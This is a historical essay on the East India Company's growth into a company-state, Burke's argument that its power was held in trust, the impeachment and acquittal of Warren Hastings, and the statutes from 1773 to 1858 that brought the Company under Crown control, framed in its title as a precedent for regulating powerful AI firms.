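# The Impeachment of Warren Hastings as a Precedent for Holding Powerful AI Firms to Account

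## The East India Company and Burke's case for controlling it

In the impeachment of Warren Hastings, which lasted from 1787 to 1795, the British House of Commons prosecuted the East India Company's first Governor-General of Bengal before the House of Lords, which acquitted him. Writers on artificial intelligence who want a precedent for private firms with state-like powers often turn to the Company, and a few turn to the trial. The trial appeals to them partly because Parliament failed to convict the Company's most powerful official even after years of inquiries into the Company.

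### How a trading company came to govern

Elizabeth I chartered the Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. As Robins explains in *The Corporation That Changed the World* (2012), such a charter was a special privilege for a venture that mixed private profit with some public purpose, and the holder had to seek its renewal, usually every twenty years. Between 1699 and 1774 the Company accounted for 13 to 15 per cent of Britain's imports.

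The charter also let the Company make laws and punish offenders, so long as its laws did not conflict with England's. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, traces how later grants added to these powers. In 1661 the Company gained the right to raise its own forces, appoint their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 the Crown gave it Bombay, in a grant that used the word "sovereignty" for the first time, and from 1677 it could mint money. Historians call a chartered corporation that also governed a company-state.

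Accounts differ on whether the directors in London wanted to govern. Parker (1977) describes a board of merchants and financiers who resisted every move by their employees in India to take territory, until French rivalry and the decline of the Mughal Empire, then the dominant power in India, forced the Company to fight. Srivastava cites letters from the directors that suggest otherwise. In 1689 the directors told their council in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, since revenue "must make us a nation in India". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in 1689 the Company still depended on Mughal permission to trade and lacked the means to act on such an ambition.

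The East India Company's troops, commanded by Robert Clive, defeated the nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, this victory and a second at Buxar in 1764 gave the Company control of the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Mughal emperor gave that control legal form in 1765 by granting the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the provinces' taxes. The Company now had an income that did not depend on trade, much of which it spent on soldiers.

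Clive told the Commons in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns" of a country with twenty million subjects, an income of five to six million pounds a year and an army of fifty thousand. Edmund Burke, the Irish-born Whig politician who later led the prosecution of Hastings, gave the House larger figures in *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*: thirty million people, seven million pounds and sixty thousand men. Burke was counting the Company's possessions across all of India, and neither man had a census. By either estimate, a corporation owned by private shareholders ruled several times as many people as lived in Great Britain.

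The emperor's grant also raised a legal question about where the Company's power came from. The Crown claimed any territory that British subjects conquered, but the *diwani* was formally a gift from a foreign sovereign, so the Company could say that it owed this power to nobody in London. Srivastava finds that the directors moved towards this view after the conquest of Bengal. They had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company in 1698, but by the 1770s they spoke only of rights.

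### Who could check the Company

Final authority in the Company lay with the shareholders. Anyone with £500 of stock had one vote in their General Court, however much more he owned. Indians who paid the Company's taxes had no place in it. According to Robins, more than a thousand shareholders gathered each April to elect the 24 directors, and until 1784 they could overrule the directors' decisions. On paper this is stronger shareholder control than most modern companies have. The shareholders used it mainly to protect their dividends. When the directors offered the government Bengal's surplus revenue in 1766, in exchange for a longer charter and a fixed dividend of 15 per cent, the shareholders rejected the offer as too generous to the state. The following May they voted themselves a dividend of 12.5 per cent, which was lower than the rate in the offer but still claimed a substantial part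 of the revenue the government wanted. Elections were also easy to rig, since rich shareholders could lend stock to their friends shortly before the vote and take it back afterwards. Bowen (2009), in *The ‘Little Parliament’*, notes that historians have usually described the General Court as corrupt and disorderly, much as they once described the Commons of the same period.

Distance made it hard for the directors to control the Company's men in India. A letter from London took about five months to arrive, so a reply took ten, and Srivastava observes that the men could start a major war and conclude a peace in the interval. Robins gives up to two years for a ship's round trip. The directors therefore sent precise orders about the thread and weave of the cloth they wanted, but left relations with Indian rulers largely to their men in India. Salaries barely covered living expenses, but the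 Company let its servants trade within Asia on their own account, so an ambitious man made his fortune from his position. Adam Smith, whom Robins quotes, censured "the situation in which they are placed" rather than the individuals.

Parliament had the legal power to do almost anything to the Company, but it had little idea what to do. Bowen (2009), in *The policy-makers*, judges that most politicians were "ill-equipped" for the Indian problems that reached them in the 1760s, because India had hardly figured at Westminster before. The state also took a share of the proceeds. In the settlement that followed the quarrel over Bengal's revenue, the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and ministers put off deciding who was sovereign in Bengal.

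The Company had been buying influence in Parliament for much longer than that. According to Dalrymple's *The Pillage of an Empire*, a parliamentary investigation in the 1690s found that it had been paying £1,200 a year to prominent members and ministers and using its own shares as bribes. The Company's governor went to prison over the scandal. By the 1770s the worry had shifted to "nabobs", men who came home rich from India and bought estates and seats in the Commons. UK Parliament's *The East India Company and public opinion* records the fear that they, their agents and those who took their bribes would form an unbeatable bloc there. Paul Benfield, a notorious creditor of the Nawab of Arcot, bought his way into the Commons in 1780.

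It is unclear how many members of Parliament held Company stock. The historian William Dalrymple, in an interview with Indian Link, spoke of "the 40 per cent of employees in parliament who own shares", but he gave no year and may have meant either all members or only those with a Company career. Another common figure is nearly a quarter. The number would depend on whether one counted everyone who had ever owned stock, everyone who owned it in a given year, or only those with the £500 of stock needed to vote. Until someone ties either figure to a particular Parliament and definition, it is safer to say, as Robins does, that "many" members had been shareholders. Owning stock also did not necessarily make a member loyal to the Company. Robins notes that when the Company's finances collapsed in 1772 and the share price fell, the shareholding members became a powerful body of aggrieved politicians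 and helped to bring on the state's intervention.

### Hastings and the Bengal council

Hastings had spent most of his adult life in the Company's service. He became Governor of Bengal in 1772 and Governor-General the next year, when Parliament created that post as part of its rescue of the Company. He remained Governor-General until 1785. He was fluent in local languages and a patron of Indian scholarship. *In Defence of Intrinsic Human Rights* (Monaghan, 2011) stresses that he was employed by the Company, not the Crown, and that he never had much political support in England. He depended on his friends among the shareholders.

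Hastings had less power than his title suggested, because the Governor-General sat on a council of five and had to accept its majority. Parliament had named three of the other members. The ablest of the three was Philip Francis, a former War Office clerk who arrived in 1774 convinced that Hastings was corrupt. Francis also wanted the post himself. For two years he and his allies outvoted Hastings on nearly everything, until one of them died and Hastings gained control through his casting vote. The feud ended in a duel in 1780, in which Hastings wounded Francis. Francis then went home, entered Parliament and supplied Burke with much of what he knew about Bengal. The prosecution thus owed a good deal to a defeated rival, as Hastings's defenders often pointed out.

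The checks on a Governor-General were tested in 1782, when the Commons asked for Hastings's dismissal and the Company kept him. In June Parliament called on the directors to remove him over his treatment of the raja of Benares, and in August they agreed. By October the news from India's wars had improved, and the Company withdrew the removal, saying it would be improper to recall a man serving with such "uncommon exertions". Srivastava, working from the Company's minutes, attributes the reversal to the directors, while Monaghan says that the shareholders blocked the recall. Both may be right, since the shareholders could overrule the board.

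### Burke's argument of 1783

The next attempt to control the Company came in November 1783, when Charles James Fox, a minister in a short-lived coalition government, proposed a bill to put its affairs under commissioners named by Parliament. Burke had drafted much of the plan, and his speech defending it on 1 December contains his fullest statement of why Parliament had the right to interfere.

The bill's opponents called it an attack on "the chartered rights of men", and Burke began with that phrase. He argued that some charters, above all Magna Carta, put into writing rights that people have anyway. Magna Carta, he said, existed "to restrain power, and to destroy monopoly", whereas the Company's charter established a monopoly and created power. Burke classed both the Company's political power and its commercial monopoly as grants that at least suspended the natural rights of everyone else,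 though later readers sometimes take him to be separating its right to govern from its right to trade.

Burke then conceded far more than he needed to. He said that the Company's rights were genuine, that King and Parliament had confirmed them, and that the Company had paid for them "over and over again". He therefore could not take the easy route of finding a flaw in the charter. In return, he asked for a single premise, that nobody has power over other people by nature, so whoever holds such power, or a privilege that shuts others out, ought to use it ultimately for those people's benefit.

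If that is right, the Company held its powers in trust, as a trustee manages an estate for someone else, and did not own them as ordinary property. Burke argued that "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable", and that the power should cease when its holder departs substantially from the purpose that justified it.

Burke argued that the Company was accountable to Parliament, "from whom their trust was derived". His opponents held that Parliament could not take back a charter it had sold. He replied that it had sold "our authority, not our controul", because a legislature has no right to sell its duties. He thought the sale made Parliament's duty heavier, because Parliament had given the Company its power and would be an accomplice if it watched the abuse and did nothing.

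Burke argued that Parliament could seize a company only if four conditions were met: the object affected was important, the abuse was great, the abuse was habitual, and the company as then constituted could not cure it. Much of the rest of the speech gives evidence that the East India Company met these conditions. According to Burke, the Company stationed troops in Oudh, a nominally independent state north-west of Bengal, and charged its ruler for them. A British official at the ruler's court took over tax revenues to cover the cost, debts piled up, and further revenues went to meet the debts. Burke estimated that Oudh's yearly revenue had fallen from more than £3 million to less than £1.3 million in four or five years, though he admitted that the accounts were obscure.

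The idea of a trust was not new. *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2019) quotes an opinion from the quarrel of that year that the Company's share of Bengal's revenue was not private property but was held "in trust for the public purposes of India". Burke later extended the idea from money to power itself. Srivastava notes that in 1767 he still supported the Company and worried that ministers were violating its charter.

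The weakest part of Burke's argument is the claim that the Company's power came from Parliament. This was roughly true of the monopoly and the army, but the Mughal emperor granted the right to tax Bengal. Burke could answer that the Company would never have been in Bengal without its charter, and that it acted there under British authority whatever the emperor had signed. That is a good reply to a technical legal objection, though it depends on Parliament having made the Company's conduct possible rather than having granted each power.

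Burke also saw that the trust would be hard to enforce, because the people it was meant to benefit had no vote or voice in Parliament, while the returning nabobs had both. "They marry into your families; they enter into your senate", he told the House. He warned that reform would hurt people who could return a kindness or resent an injury, and would save people who could not even give thanks. His principle established that Parliament ought to call the Company to account, but it gave members no self-interested reason to do so.

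### Impeachment

Fox's bill failed in the Lords within weeks. It concerned how the Company should govern in future. To deal with what the Company's servants had already done, Parliament had an older instrument, impeachment, in which the House of Commons accuses and the House of Lords tries. The Commons votes separate accusations, called articles of charge, and appoints some of its members as managers to present the case. The Lords hear the evidence and decide on each article by majority. The offences were treason and "high crimes and misdemeanours", a phrase loose enough to cover abuses of power that no statute mentioned. A convicted man could be imprisoned or heavily fined, and in earlier centuries some had been executed.

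Most of the people the Commons had impeached were ministers, including the Lord President of the Council, accused in the bribery scandal of the 1690s. But it could also impeach people who did not serve the Crown and people who had left their posts. The Commons could therefore impeach Hastings, a private company's employee who had come home in 1785, for what he had done in India.

Parliament could not impeach the Company, because the Lords tried individuals, and articles of charge had to name a man and say what he had done. This focus on individuals fit poorly with Burke's own argument in 1783. He had told the Commons that the boys who went out to India were no worse than the boys at school in England, and that they went wrong because they had power before they were fit for it.

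## The trial of Warren Hastings, 1786 to 1795

Almost as soon as Hastings landed in 1785, Burke promised to raise his conduct in the Commons. Monaghan thinks little would have come of this if Hastings had not challenged Burke to prove his accusations. In April and May 1786 Burke presented the House with twenty-two charges. His party had lost the election of 1784 badly, so the charges could pass only if some of the government's supporters voted for them.

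Hastings asked to answer in person, but his defence did not help him. It ran into a second day, and the clerks had to read out the last part. Even so, the Commons rejected the first charge by 119 votes to 67. That charge concerned the Rohilla War of 1774, in which Hastings had hired out Company troops to the ruler of Oudh to conquer a neighbouring people. Henry Dundas, the minister who dealt with India, had replied that an earlier government endorsed Hastings's conduct by reappointing him.

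The next charge concerned Hastings's treatment of Chait Singh, the raja of Benares. William Pitt, the prime minister, commended Hastings in the first half of his speech but then supported the charge, which passed by 119 votes to 79. The Commons went on to pass other charges, and in May 1787 it impeached Hastings on twenty articles.

Nobody has settled why Pitt turned against Hastings. Some contemporaries thought that Dundas wanted to keep a rival out of Indian policy. Others thought Pitt was avoiding a trap, since Fox had hoped to make him defend the Company in public, which would have been awkward because Company men had paid for Pitt's election. P. J. Marshall, whose 1965 book is the standard study of the trial, found that the people closest to Pitt believed he had judged the case on its merits. Whatever his reason, the prosecution needed the government's consent. Conor Cruise O'Brien,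 a biographer of Burke whom Monaghan quotes, points out that Pitt's majority could have ended it at any time.

### The demands on Chait Singh

Chait Singh paid the Company a regular sum under an agreement it had made when it confirmed him as ruler of Benares. In 1778 Britain went to war with France. The fighting exhausted Bengal's treasury, and London, which was also paying for the American war, could send no bullion. Hastings looked for money outside Bengal and asked Chait Singh for more than the agreement required, in cash and later in cavalry. Chait Singh fell behind on the money and did not send the cavalry.

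In 1781 Hastings went to Benares with a small escort, intending to exact a large fine from Chait Singh. Chait Singh begged forgiveness, but Hastings had him arrested in his own capital. Chait Singh's followers rebelled, inflicted heavy losses on the escort and forced Hastings to retreat to a fortified position until help came. Chait Singh fled and lost his state.

The managers argued that Chait Singh was a hereditary prince who owed only what he had agreed to pay. They said the extra demands broke the Company's word, and that a shortage of money was no excuse. They also blamed Hastings for the revolt. Hastings answered that Chait Singh was a zamindar, a landholder who collected revenue on the Company's behalf, and that a zamindar had to help his superior in an emergency. Penderel Moon, a biographer of Hastings who had served in the Indian Civil Service, agrees with Hastings about Chait Singh's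 status. Marshall adds that the revolt showed signs of preparation, which weakens the claim that the arrest alone caused it.

Pitt's objection applied whether Chait Singh was a prince or a zamindar, since a fine can be too large for either. He called this one "beyond all proportion exorbitant, unjust, and tyrannical". Moon comes close to the same position. In the passages Monaghan quotes, he finds the demands for money neither harsh nor unwarranted, but attributes Hastings's treatment of Chait Singh to the "fatal temptations of despotic power".

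When the Lords voted in 1795, six peers found Hastings guilty on this article and twenty-three found him not guilty. Hastings had never denied the demands or the arrest, so the peers mainly had to decide whether such conduct was a crime.

### The Begums, presents and contracts

The article on the Begums of Oudh (also spelled Awadh) arose from the same shortage of money. The Begums, the mother and the widow of Oudh's late ruler, held a treasure of about £2 million under a Company-guaranteed settlement with his son. Oudh owed the Company £1.4 million, and in 1781 Hastings backed the son in seizing the treasure to pay this debt.

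The managers said that Hastings had broken the guarantee and that the Begums and their servants had suffered cruelly. Hastings replied that the money rightfully belonged to the son, and that the Begums had sided with Chait Singh. Marshall thinks Hastings was right about who owned the money, but notes that the son had given up his claim in the settlement. The Begums themselves wrote in support of Hastings during the trial. Six peers voted guilty on this article too.

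The charge on presents accused Hastings of taking bribes. Since the 1770s, his enemies had publicised a payment of 150,000 rupees that he received in 1772 from Mani Begum, a widow in the household of the Nawab of Bengal. Moon describes it as an entertainment allowance of 2,000 rupees a day. He thinks it was grossly excessive, but the Nawab's treasury recorded it openly and had paid two earlier governors at the same rate.

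The contracts were much better documented. The directors had ordered that the Company's contracts in Bengal be advertised and given to the lowest bidder, and that those for army provisions and bullocks last one year. The charge, printed in *The Works Of The Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. IX*, lists many cases in which Hastings did otherwise. He gave George Templer a three-year contract for feeding the Company's elephants, although the council had an offer nearly 30 per cent lower. He made his private secretary, John Belli, the agent for supplying the garrison at Calcutta and secured him a commission of 30 per cent, although local merchants had advised that 20 per cent would be fair. In September 1779, a month before his own legal term expired, he granted several contracts for five years.

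Hastings explained that he wanted to protect men connected with him from "future oppression". Burke concluded that Hastings was buying supporters at the Company's expense. That is a reasonable inference, since the council had outvoted Hastings for two years and he had good reason to want supporters. But a peer could accept all the documents, which proved that Hastings had disobeyed the directors, and still doubt that he had acted corruptly.

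Two of the most notorious accusations against Hastings, over the Rohilla War and the death of Nandakumar, never reached the Lords as articles. Nandakumar was an Indian official who accused Hastings of corruption in 1775. He was hanged for forgery soon afterwards, following a trial before a judge who was Hastings's old schoolfriend.

### Seven years in Westminster Hall

The trial opened on 13 February 1788 before a crowd that included the Queen. Burke's opening speech took four days. Lord Thurlow, the Lord Chancellor, presided. He was another friend of Hastings, and had lobbied Pitt to make Hastings a peer.

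Thurlow persuaded the Lords early on to hear the whole prosecution and then the whole defence before voting on anything. The managers had wanted them to hear and decide the articles one at a time, as the Commons had done. The decision mattered because a single speech could no longer win the vote on an article, and years would pass between the managers' evidence and the verdict.

The court was not sitting for most of that time. In March 1794 the Commons asked the managers to explain the delay, and Burke wrote their reply, which appears in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke, Vol. XI*. He counted 118 sitting days in six years, including thirty-five in 1788 and only five in 1791. The Lords stopped the trial whenever Parliament rose for the year, and again in the middle of each session while the judges toured the country to hold local trials. A general election in 1790 started a long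 argument about whether an impeachment could continue after the Parliament that began it was dissolved. The prosecution used seventy of the 118 days and the defence forty-five. The managers dropped most of the twenty articles and brought evidence on a handful.

### Which rules of evidence?

Burke blamed the number of sitting days mainly on arguments about evidence. Hastings's lawyers objected sixty-two times to documents or witnesses. Twelve times the Lords referred the question to the judges who attended as their legal advisers, and each time they followed the judges' answer.

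The judges applied the rules of the ordinary criminal courts. Burke thought that these rules had no authority in an impeachment and that only the "law and usage of Parliament" applied. His best precedent was the trial of Henry Sacheverell, a clergyman whom the Commons impeached over two sermons in 1710. The judges in that case advised that an ordinary indictment had to quote the offending words exactly, but the Lords ruled that an impeachment did not and let the conviction stand.

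Burke also argued that strict rules of evidence serve to protect the poor and obscure people whom ordinary courts mostly try, and who have the whole weight of the community against them. A governor, by contrast, commits his offences with the force of the state behind him and controls the machinery that would normally detect them. His victims are afraid to complain, and may flatter him instead. Burke therefore wanted the Lords to hear any relevant evidence unless Parliament's own precedents excluded it, and to decide afterwards how much it was worth. He said they could be trusted to discount bad evidence because they were judges as well as jurors.

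Burke's precedents were weaker than he made them sound. Sacheverell's case was about how precisely the Commons must word an accusation, not how they must prove it. On proof, Burke could find only one earlier impeachment in which the Lords had refused evidence from the Commons. That suggests the Lords had usually been lenient, but it does not show they had to be. Thurlow also had authority on his side. Monaghan cites the Oxford lecturer Richard Wooddeson, who taught in the same period that impeachments and ordinary prosecutions shared the same rules of evidence. There was also an obvious objection of fairness, since a man whom the Commons prosecute has the weight of the community against him too, however powerful he used to be.

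Burke's complaint about secrecy was stronger. The judges gave their answers to the Lords in private and without reasons, although he had found at least twenty-seven precedents for giving them in open court. In April 1790, the managers tried to show that Kelleram, who had leased the revenues of some land from Hastings, had fallen far behind with the rent. The judges replied that this evidence was inadmissible under the article of impeachment at issue, but they stated no principle, so the managers could not tell which of their remaining documents would be inadmissible for the same reason.

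### Necessity and arbitrary power

Hastings defended his conduct in India in two ways. He said war had left him no choice, because the Company would have lost its position without the money. He also said the Lords should not judge him by British standards, because rulers in India had always exercised arbitrary power, meaning power that no law limited, and he had inherited theirs.

According to *The Low Principles of Jurisprudence* (Goodman, 2020), Burke sometimes accepted pleas of necessity but denied that necessity could become a regular principle of government. By that standard, Hastings had a fair defence for his first demands for money, which he made during a war, but a much weaker one for the fine, which was a punishment.

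Burke answered Hastings's plea of arbitrary power on 16 February 1788, telling the Lords that nobody could have granted him such power. Neither the Company, the King nor Parliament had it to give, he argued, because no human being can rightfully hold it over another. The argument is consistent with his earlier claim that all political power is a trust. It also meant that Hastings could not defend himself by citing a grant from an Indian ruler, since a Mughal emperor could no more give away arbitrary power than a British king could.

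Burke also answered that Hastings had his facts wrong, because Indian rulers had governed under law. He cited Islamic jurisprudence and the *Institutes* of Timur, the conqueror from whom the Mughals claimed descent. Goodman points out that the *Institutes* were a seventeenth-century forgery, though Burke and his contemporaries seem not to have known it. This mistake weakens Burke's historical claim but not his moral argument, which would hold even if every earlier ruler of Bengal had been a despot.

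Burke called Hastings's position "geographical morality", a name that has lasted. It meant that duties change with latitude and that the virtues die when a ship crosses the equator. He insisted that "the laws of morality are the same everywhere", and that extortion or bribery in England was extortion or bribery in Asia. Hastings's defenders reasonably object that he sponsored translations of Hindu law and tried to govern through local institutions, so it is odd to portray him as thinking Indians had no law worth respecting. But his respect for Indian law also made it harder for him to claim a power above it.

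Goodman sees a contradiction on each side. Hastings wanted strict law in Westminster and political discretion in Benares. Burke praised India for its courts and legal traditions while dismissing the common law's rules as "low" and "mean". Burke's contradiction is easier to resolve, because in both places he wanted law to restrain people with power, and he thought the English rules of evidence were protecting a powerful man in this trial. He then had to persuade the peers to convict Hastings under natural law, which no statute set out.

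### The verdict and what it cost

Burke's closing speech lasted nine days, ending in June 1794. The verdict came ten months later, on 23 April 1795. According to The Freemasons' Magazine, the peers went to Westminster Hall soon after noon and had acquitted Hastings by about two o'clock. They answered sixteen questions, and UK Parliament's *Later state trials* records a verdict of not guilty on all of them. It gives the trial's length as 142 sitting days, though some counts are slightly higher.

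According to Macaulay's essay on Hastings (1841), only twenty-nine peers voted, and six of them found him guilty on each of the charges concerning Chait Singh and the Begums. Monaghan puts the number of voters at thirty. The majority for acquittal was larger on most other questions and unanimous on some.

The defence had cost Hastings about £70,000. The Company's directors voted to repay him, but the law no longer let them spend its money so freely. *The captain-general of iniquity*, by AM, a publisher of digitised archives, reports that when the Company's chairman asked for a full account of his fortune, Hastings replied that apart from his house he owned a diamond and shares in two ships, and had no ready money. Instead of repaying him, the Company gave him £4,000 a year, backdated to his return from India. He was poor partly because he had bought and rebuilt his family's old estate during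 the trial. He never held office again, and was technically insolvent when he died in 1818.

### Why the Lords acquitted him

Distance, the usual explanation for Hastings's acquittal, accounts for only part of it. The managers could not easily compel witnesses to come from India, and Hastings refused to hand over his private papers. They still had plenty of proof of what he did, and Burke himself told the Commons that their evidence consisted of material Hastings had sent to the directors under his own hand. But they lacked proof of why he did it, and they had few Indian witnesses to describe how his actions had affected people there. This hurt them most on the charge about presents, where they had to show that payments were bribes. Strict rules of evidence also did most harm there, by excluding circumstantial facts from which a peer might have inferred corruption. Neither distance nor the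 rules of evidence explains the verdict on Benares, where the main acts were not in dispute and the Lords still acquitted him by 23 to 6.

The length of the trial worked against the managers. About a third of the peers who had attended the opening were dead by the end, and most of the survivors had not heard enough to vote. After 1789 the public was far more interested in the French Revolution. A London Review of Books review of Jeremy Bernstein's biography of Hastings describes how Burke had to ask the Speaker to help get even a few members of the Commons to attend his closing speech. Boredom removed the pressure that had made an acquittal look risky in 1788, though it was not enough to acquit Hastings by itself.

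Burke's conduct embarrassed the prosecution. He called Hastings "a Weasel and a Rat", and one newspaper said that Burke was mad. In 1789 he told the Lords that Hastings had murdered Nandakumar, a charge that was not in the articles of impeachment. Hastings complained to the Commons, which censured Burke, its chief prosecutor, and the dispute delayed the trial by ten days. Francis's part in the case was also an embarrassment, and the Commons had refused to let him serve as a manager because of his quarrel with Hastings. But his grudge did not make the charges false, and the contracts charge rested on the directors' own letters.

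Meanwhile the defence grew stronger. Lord Cornwallis, Hastings's successor in Bengal, came home and testified in 1794 that Indians held Hastings in high regard. Burke's point that frightened subjects flatter their rulers applies to the Begums' letters, but hardly to Cornwallis. Thurlow, no longer Lord Chancellor, repeatedly reminded the peers during their final deliberations that they had to acquit wherever the managers had not brought enough evidence.

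Many historians think the Lords were right to acquit Hastings, and they have a strong case. He was on trial for crimes, with his liberty and property at stake, and was entitled to the same standard of proof as anyone else. He had to finance a war that Bengal's revenues could not pay for, while his employers wanted revenue and the government could send no money. He came home with much less money than many of his juniors. Earlier governors had taken the same allowances, and patronage like his was common throughout the Company's service. Ministers who disliked his conduct had kept him in office. Convicting him would have punished one man for what Parliament and the Company had tolerated in everyone. Marshall concludes that the managers "deserved to lose".

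O'Brien disagrees, arguing that nobody has shown the charges to be inaccurate and that Hastings's replies never refuted them. Marshall's findings are also less favorable to Hastings than his conclusion. According to Goodman, Marshall found that Hastings was probably guilty on the charges of oppression and contracts, and possibly on presents, but that the Commons had unfairly singled him out for practices widespread in British India. That is a good reason not to have impeached him alone, but a weaker one for acquitting him on the Benares charge, because few of his colleagues had done anything comparable.

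## The laws that brought the Company under state control

Parliament passed its main law for supervising the Company in 1784, while Hastings was still in office and more than three years before his trial opened, so the trial cannot have caused the law. The state took control through a series of statutes between 1773 and 1858, usually when the Company needed money or a new charter.

### The rescue of 1773

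The directors went on paying dividends of 12 per cent or more while the Company's debts passed £6 million. A war in southern India and the Bengal famine of 1770 made its position worse. Ilbert's *Government of India* (1922), a legal history of British rule, records that in July 1772 the directors admitted the Company was £1,293,000 short of what it owed over the next three months. In August the chairman told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of a million pounds could save the Company.

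North's government lent the Company £1.4 million at 4 per cent in 1773. Until the Company repaid the loan, it could not pay a dividend above 6 per cent, and it had to show the Treasury its accounts every six months. The Tea Act of the same year let it sell its tea in the American colonies without paying duty in Britain. CEI's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026), an opinion piece from an American free-market think tank, describes the Act as a way of helping the Company to repay. The loan gave the government a direct stake in the Company's income. The Company had repaid it all by 1778, but in 1781 Parliament claimed three-quarters of any profit left after an 8 per cent dividend. Ministers who expected a share of this surplus had less reason to ask how Hastings raised it.

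The Regulating Act, which Parliament passed alongside the loan, named the first Governor-General and his four councillors. For five years only the king could remove them, at the directors' request. Madras and Bombay now generally needed Bengal's consent to start a war. The directors had to send ministers copies of the correspondence they received from Bengal about revenue, war and administration. The Act also raised the stock a shareholder needed in order to vote from £500 to £1,000 and required him to have held it for a year, which made it harder to lend out votes before an election.

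The Act also banned presents from Indian rulers and stopped revenue collectors from trading on their own account. It gave the Governor-General £25,000 a year and each councillor £10,000, but it gave the collectors no salary to replace the income they lost.

The Act provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta, whose judges the Crown appointed, to punish offenders. The court could not try the Governor-General or his council for anything less than treason or felony, so a complaint of oppression against them had to go to the Court of King's Bench in London. The Act also did not settle whether the court or the council was supreme. In one dispute, the council sent Indian soldiers to drive off the sheriff's men, who were trying to serve the court's writ on a landholder. Parliament largely took the council's side in 1781. It removed revenue collection from the court's jurisdiction. It also removed the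 official acts of the Governor-General and council, except for orders that affected British subjects, so Indians lost the court's protection against these orders even though they had the most to fear from them.

### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act

Fox's bill of 1783 would have replaced the directors and the shareholders' court with seven commissioners, whom ministers could not dismiss for four years. The commissioners would have governed the Company's territories and controlled every appointment in its service. Monaghan notes that all seven were associates of the governing coalition. Opponents argued that whoever gave out the jobs in India could use them to secure a permanent majority in the Commons. George III let the peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy, and after they rejected it he dismissed the government.

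Pitt's India Act of 1784 kept the principle of state control but let the directors keep control of most appointments. It created the Board of Control, a body of six unpaid commissioners, including two senior ministers. The Board could see all the Company's papers and direct its civil, military and revenue business. When the directors drafted a dispatch to India, the Board could approve, reject or rewrite it, and the directors had to send the rewritten version. If they delayed, the Board could send its own orders. It could also send secret orders through a committee of three directors without telling the other directors.

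The shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved. They had used a similar power to keep Hastings in office. The Crown could now recall a Governor-General without the directors' agreement. These changes went much further than the Regulating Act, which had let ministers read the Company's letters but not rewrite them.

The Company's interests still influenced the Board, however. According to the historian C. H. Philips, whom Monaghan cites, in 1784 the Board ordered payment of all the Nawab of Arcot's debts without investigating them. Paul Benfield and his fellow creditors wanted this, and one of them, Richard Atkinson, had helped organise Pitt's election majority.

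The Act's provisions for punishment looked severe. It treated taking presents as extortion and required the Company's servants to declare on oath the property they had brought home from India. It also set up a special court of three judges, four peers and six members of the Commons to try offences committed in India. The court was important enough to appear in the Act's full title, quoted in Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*. Parliament revised the court's procedure in 1786, but Ilbert finds that it apparently never sat. Parliament also repealed the duty to declare fortunes that year, and it is unclear whether anyone had made a declaration by then. When the Commons chose to impeach Hastings, it therefore already had both the new court and the older option of King's Bench.

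The Act also declared that "schemes of conquest" were repugnant to the nation's wishes, and barred the Governor-General from starting most wars without orders from London. Lord Wellesley, Governor-General from 1798 to 1805, nevertheless annexed so much territory that the Company was soon in financial trouble again. The Board could rewrite dispatches, but because letters still took months to arrive, it could do little about a war that had already begun.

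### From trader to administrator

The Company held its privileges for fixed terms, so Parliament had to reconsider them about every twenty years. In 1793 Parliament renewed them with few changes, but it began to pay the Board's members and staff out of Indian revenues, so Indian taxpayers funded a supervisor that answered only to London.

The 1813 charter renewal ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India but left it its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. The directors argued that they could not govern without the profits of trade, but their accounts mixed trade with taxation so thoroughly that nobody could tell whether the Indian trade made a profit. The new Act required them to keep separate accounts for the two, forty years after the first rescue. It also stated that the Crown had "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories.

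In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopolies and told it to wind up its commercial business. The Company went on governing India, but now held it "in trust for His Majesty". Burke had also called the Company's power a trust, but for the people under it rather than the Crown. Parliament also guaranteed shareholders £630,000 a year, a return of 10.5 per cent, out of Indian revenues.

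A further Act in 1853 let the Crown appoint a third of the directors and took away their power to give out posts in India, which ministers then opened to competitive examination. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown in 1858, under a Secretary of State with a council of fifteen. The Company's directors chose seven of the council's first members. Indian revenues still paid the shareholders' dividend, and the Company remained a legal entity until it was dissolved in 1874.

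These statutes made the Company answerable to ministers, and ministers to Parliament, but they gave Indians no control over their rulers. Indian taxpayers had no vote in Parliament. The Act of 1833 said that no Indian should be barred from office because of religion, birth or colour, but it gave nobody a right to be appointed. After 1853 candidates had to sit the civil service examination in London. According to The Nation's *Empire as a Way of Life*, the British refused to hold it in India because they thought Indian teenagers "infinitely quicker" at such tests. In 1910 only 6% of this senior service's members were Indian. The Governor-General nominated the extra members of the legislative council that Parliament created in 1861. Parliament forbade them to discuss anything except legislation, because the previous council had asked inconvenient questions about the executive.

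### Why the state stopped tolerating a company-state

The usual explanation for these laws is that the Company governed badly and ran out of money. Srivastava adds another, based on the records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Researchers had only recently gained permission to photograph these records. She read in full the minutes of 600 special sessions, where any change to the charter had to be raised. Because the directors seldom used the word "sovereignty", she looked for claims about the Company's rights and counted how often they came up at directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775.

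She found that these discussions became more frequent around peace agreements with European rivals and after the grant of Bengal's revenues in 1765. In her account, negotiating as a ruler led the Company to think of itself as one, and it came to treat powers delegated by the Crown as its own. In 1773 the directors called the appointment of their officials in India "their undoubted legal right", and said they would rather go without the loan than accept North's terms.

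Srivastava thinks this change provoked the state. Earlier governments had tolerated a good deal of vagueness about who was sovereign in Asia, because European states commonly shared sovereign powers with companies and colonial governors. But a London corporation that claimed authority of its own was a rival to the state. In 1773 the Commons resolved that all territory won by conquest or treaty belonged to the state, and later Acts placed the Company more firmly under the Crown.

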